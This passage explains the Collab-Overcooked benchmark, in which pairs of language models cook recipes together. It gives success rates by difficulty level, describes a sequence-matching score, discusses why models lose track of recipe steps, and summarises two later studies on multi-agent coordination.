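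The 30 recipes have six levels of difficulty, with more joint steps at each level. Two copies of the same model attempted each recipe ten times, with a time limit of one and a half times what the fastest possible solution takes. These are the success rates for four of the 11 models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 82% | 44% | 30% |
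| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 64% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten human participants got almost perfect results at every level. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison with people does not describe current models.

To find out where teams went wrong, Sun and colleagues compared each cook's actions with correct sequences that they had written out in advance. The score for one sequence is

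(1 + β²)D / (m + β²n),

where m is the number of steps in the correct sequence, n is the number of actions the cook took, and D is the number of correct steps completed in order. The setting β = 0.95 controls the penalty for unnecessary actions. If a recipe needs eight steps and a cook takes ten actions, six of them correct and in order, the score is about 0.67. When several sequences would work, the highest score counts. A request or response is correct if the actions it involves raise this score.

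Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making the right ones. In recipes with five joint steps, four selected models handled the first step well but became less accurate on later steps. Rewriting the recipe so that each line matched one action improved results, but accuracy still declined. The models handled a later action much better when the researchers moved it to the start of the recipe.

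This suggests that the models often lost track of where they were in the recipe. A cook that does not know the next step will ask for the wrong ingredient, and a partner that follows the request will make the wrong move, so a planning mistake looks like poor teamwork. Since the cooks can discuss what they want, the benchmark also does little to test whether they can guess the meaning of a private signal.

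Teams can also finish the recipe despite poor teamwork. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested three families of models on Collab-Overcooked using more detailed measures, and included pairings of different models in each role. Teams with high success rates still repeated work, answered requests late or left them unanswered. Results depended strongly on which model took which role. Prompts that encouraged theory of mind improved some measures but did not reliably remove these problems.

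The researchers also added kitchens where either cook could complete the task alone, so working together could save time but was no longer required. *The Collaboration Gap* also separates planning from coordination, by testing 32 models on mazes alone, with a copy of themselves and with a different model. If a model can solve a maze alone but fails with a copy, it has trouble working together. A team score alone cannot distinguish this problem from poor planning.
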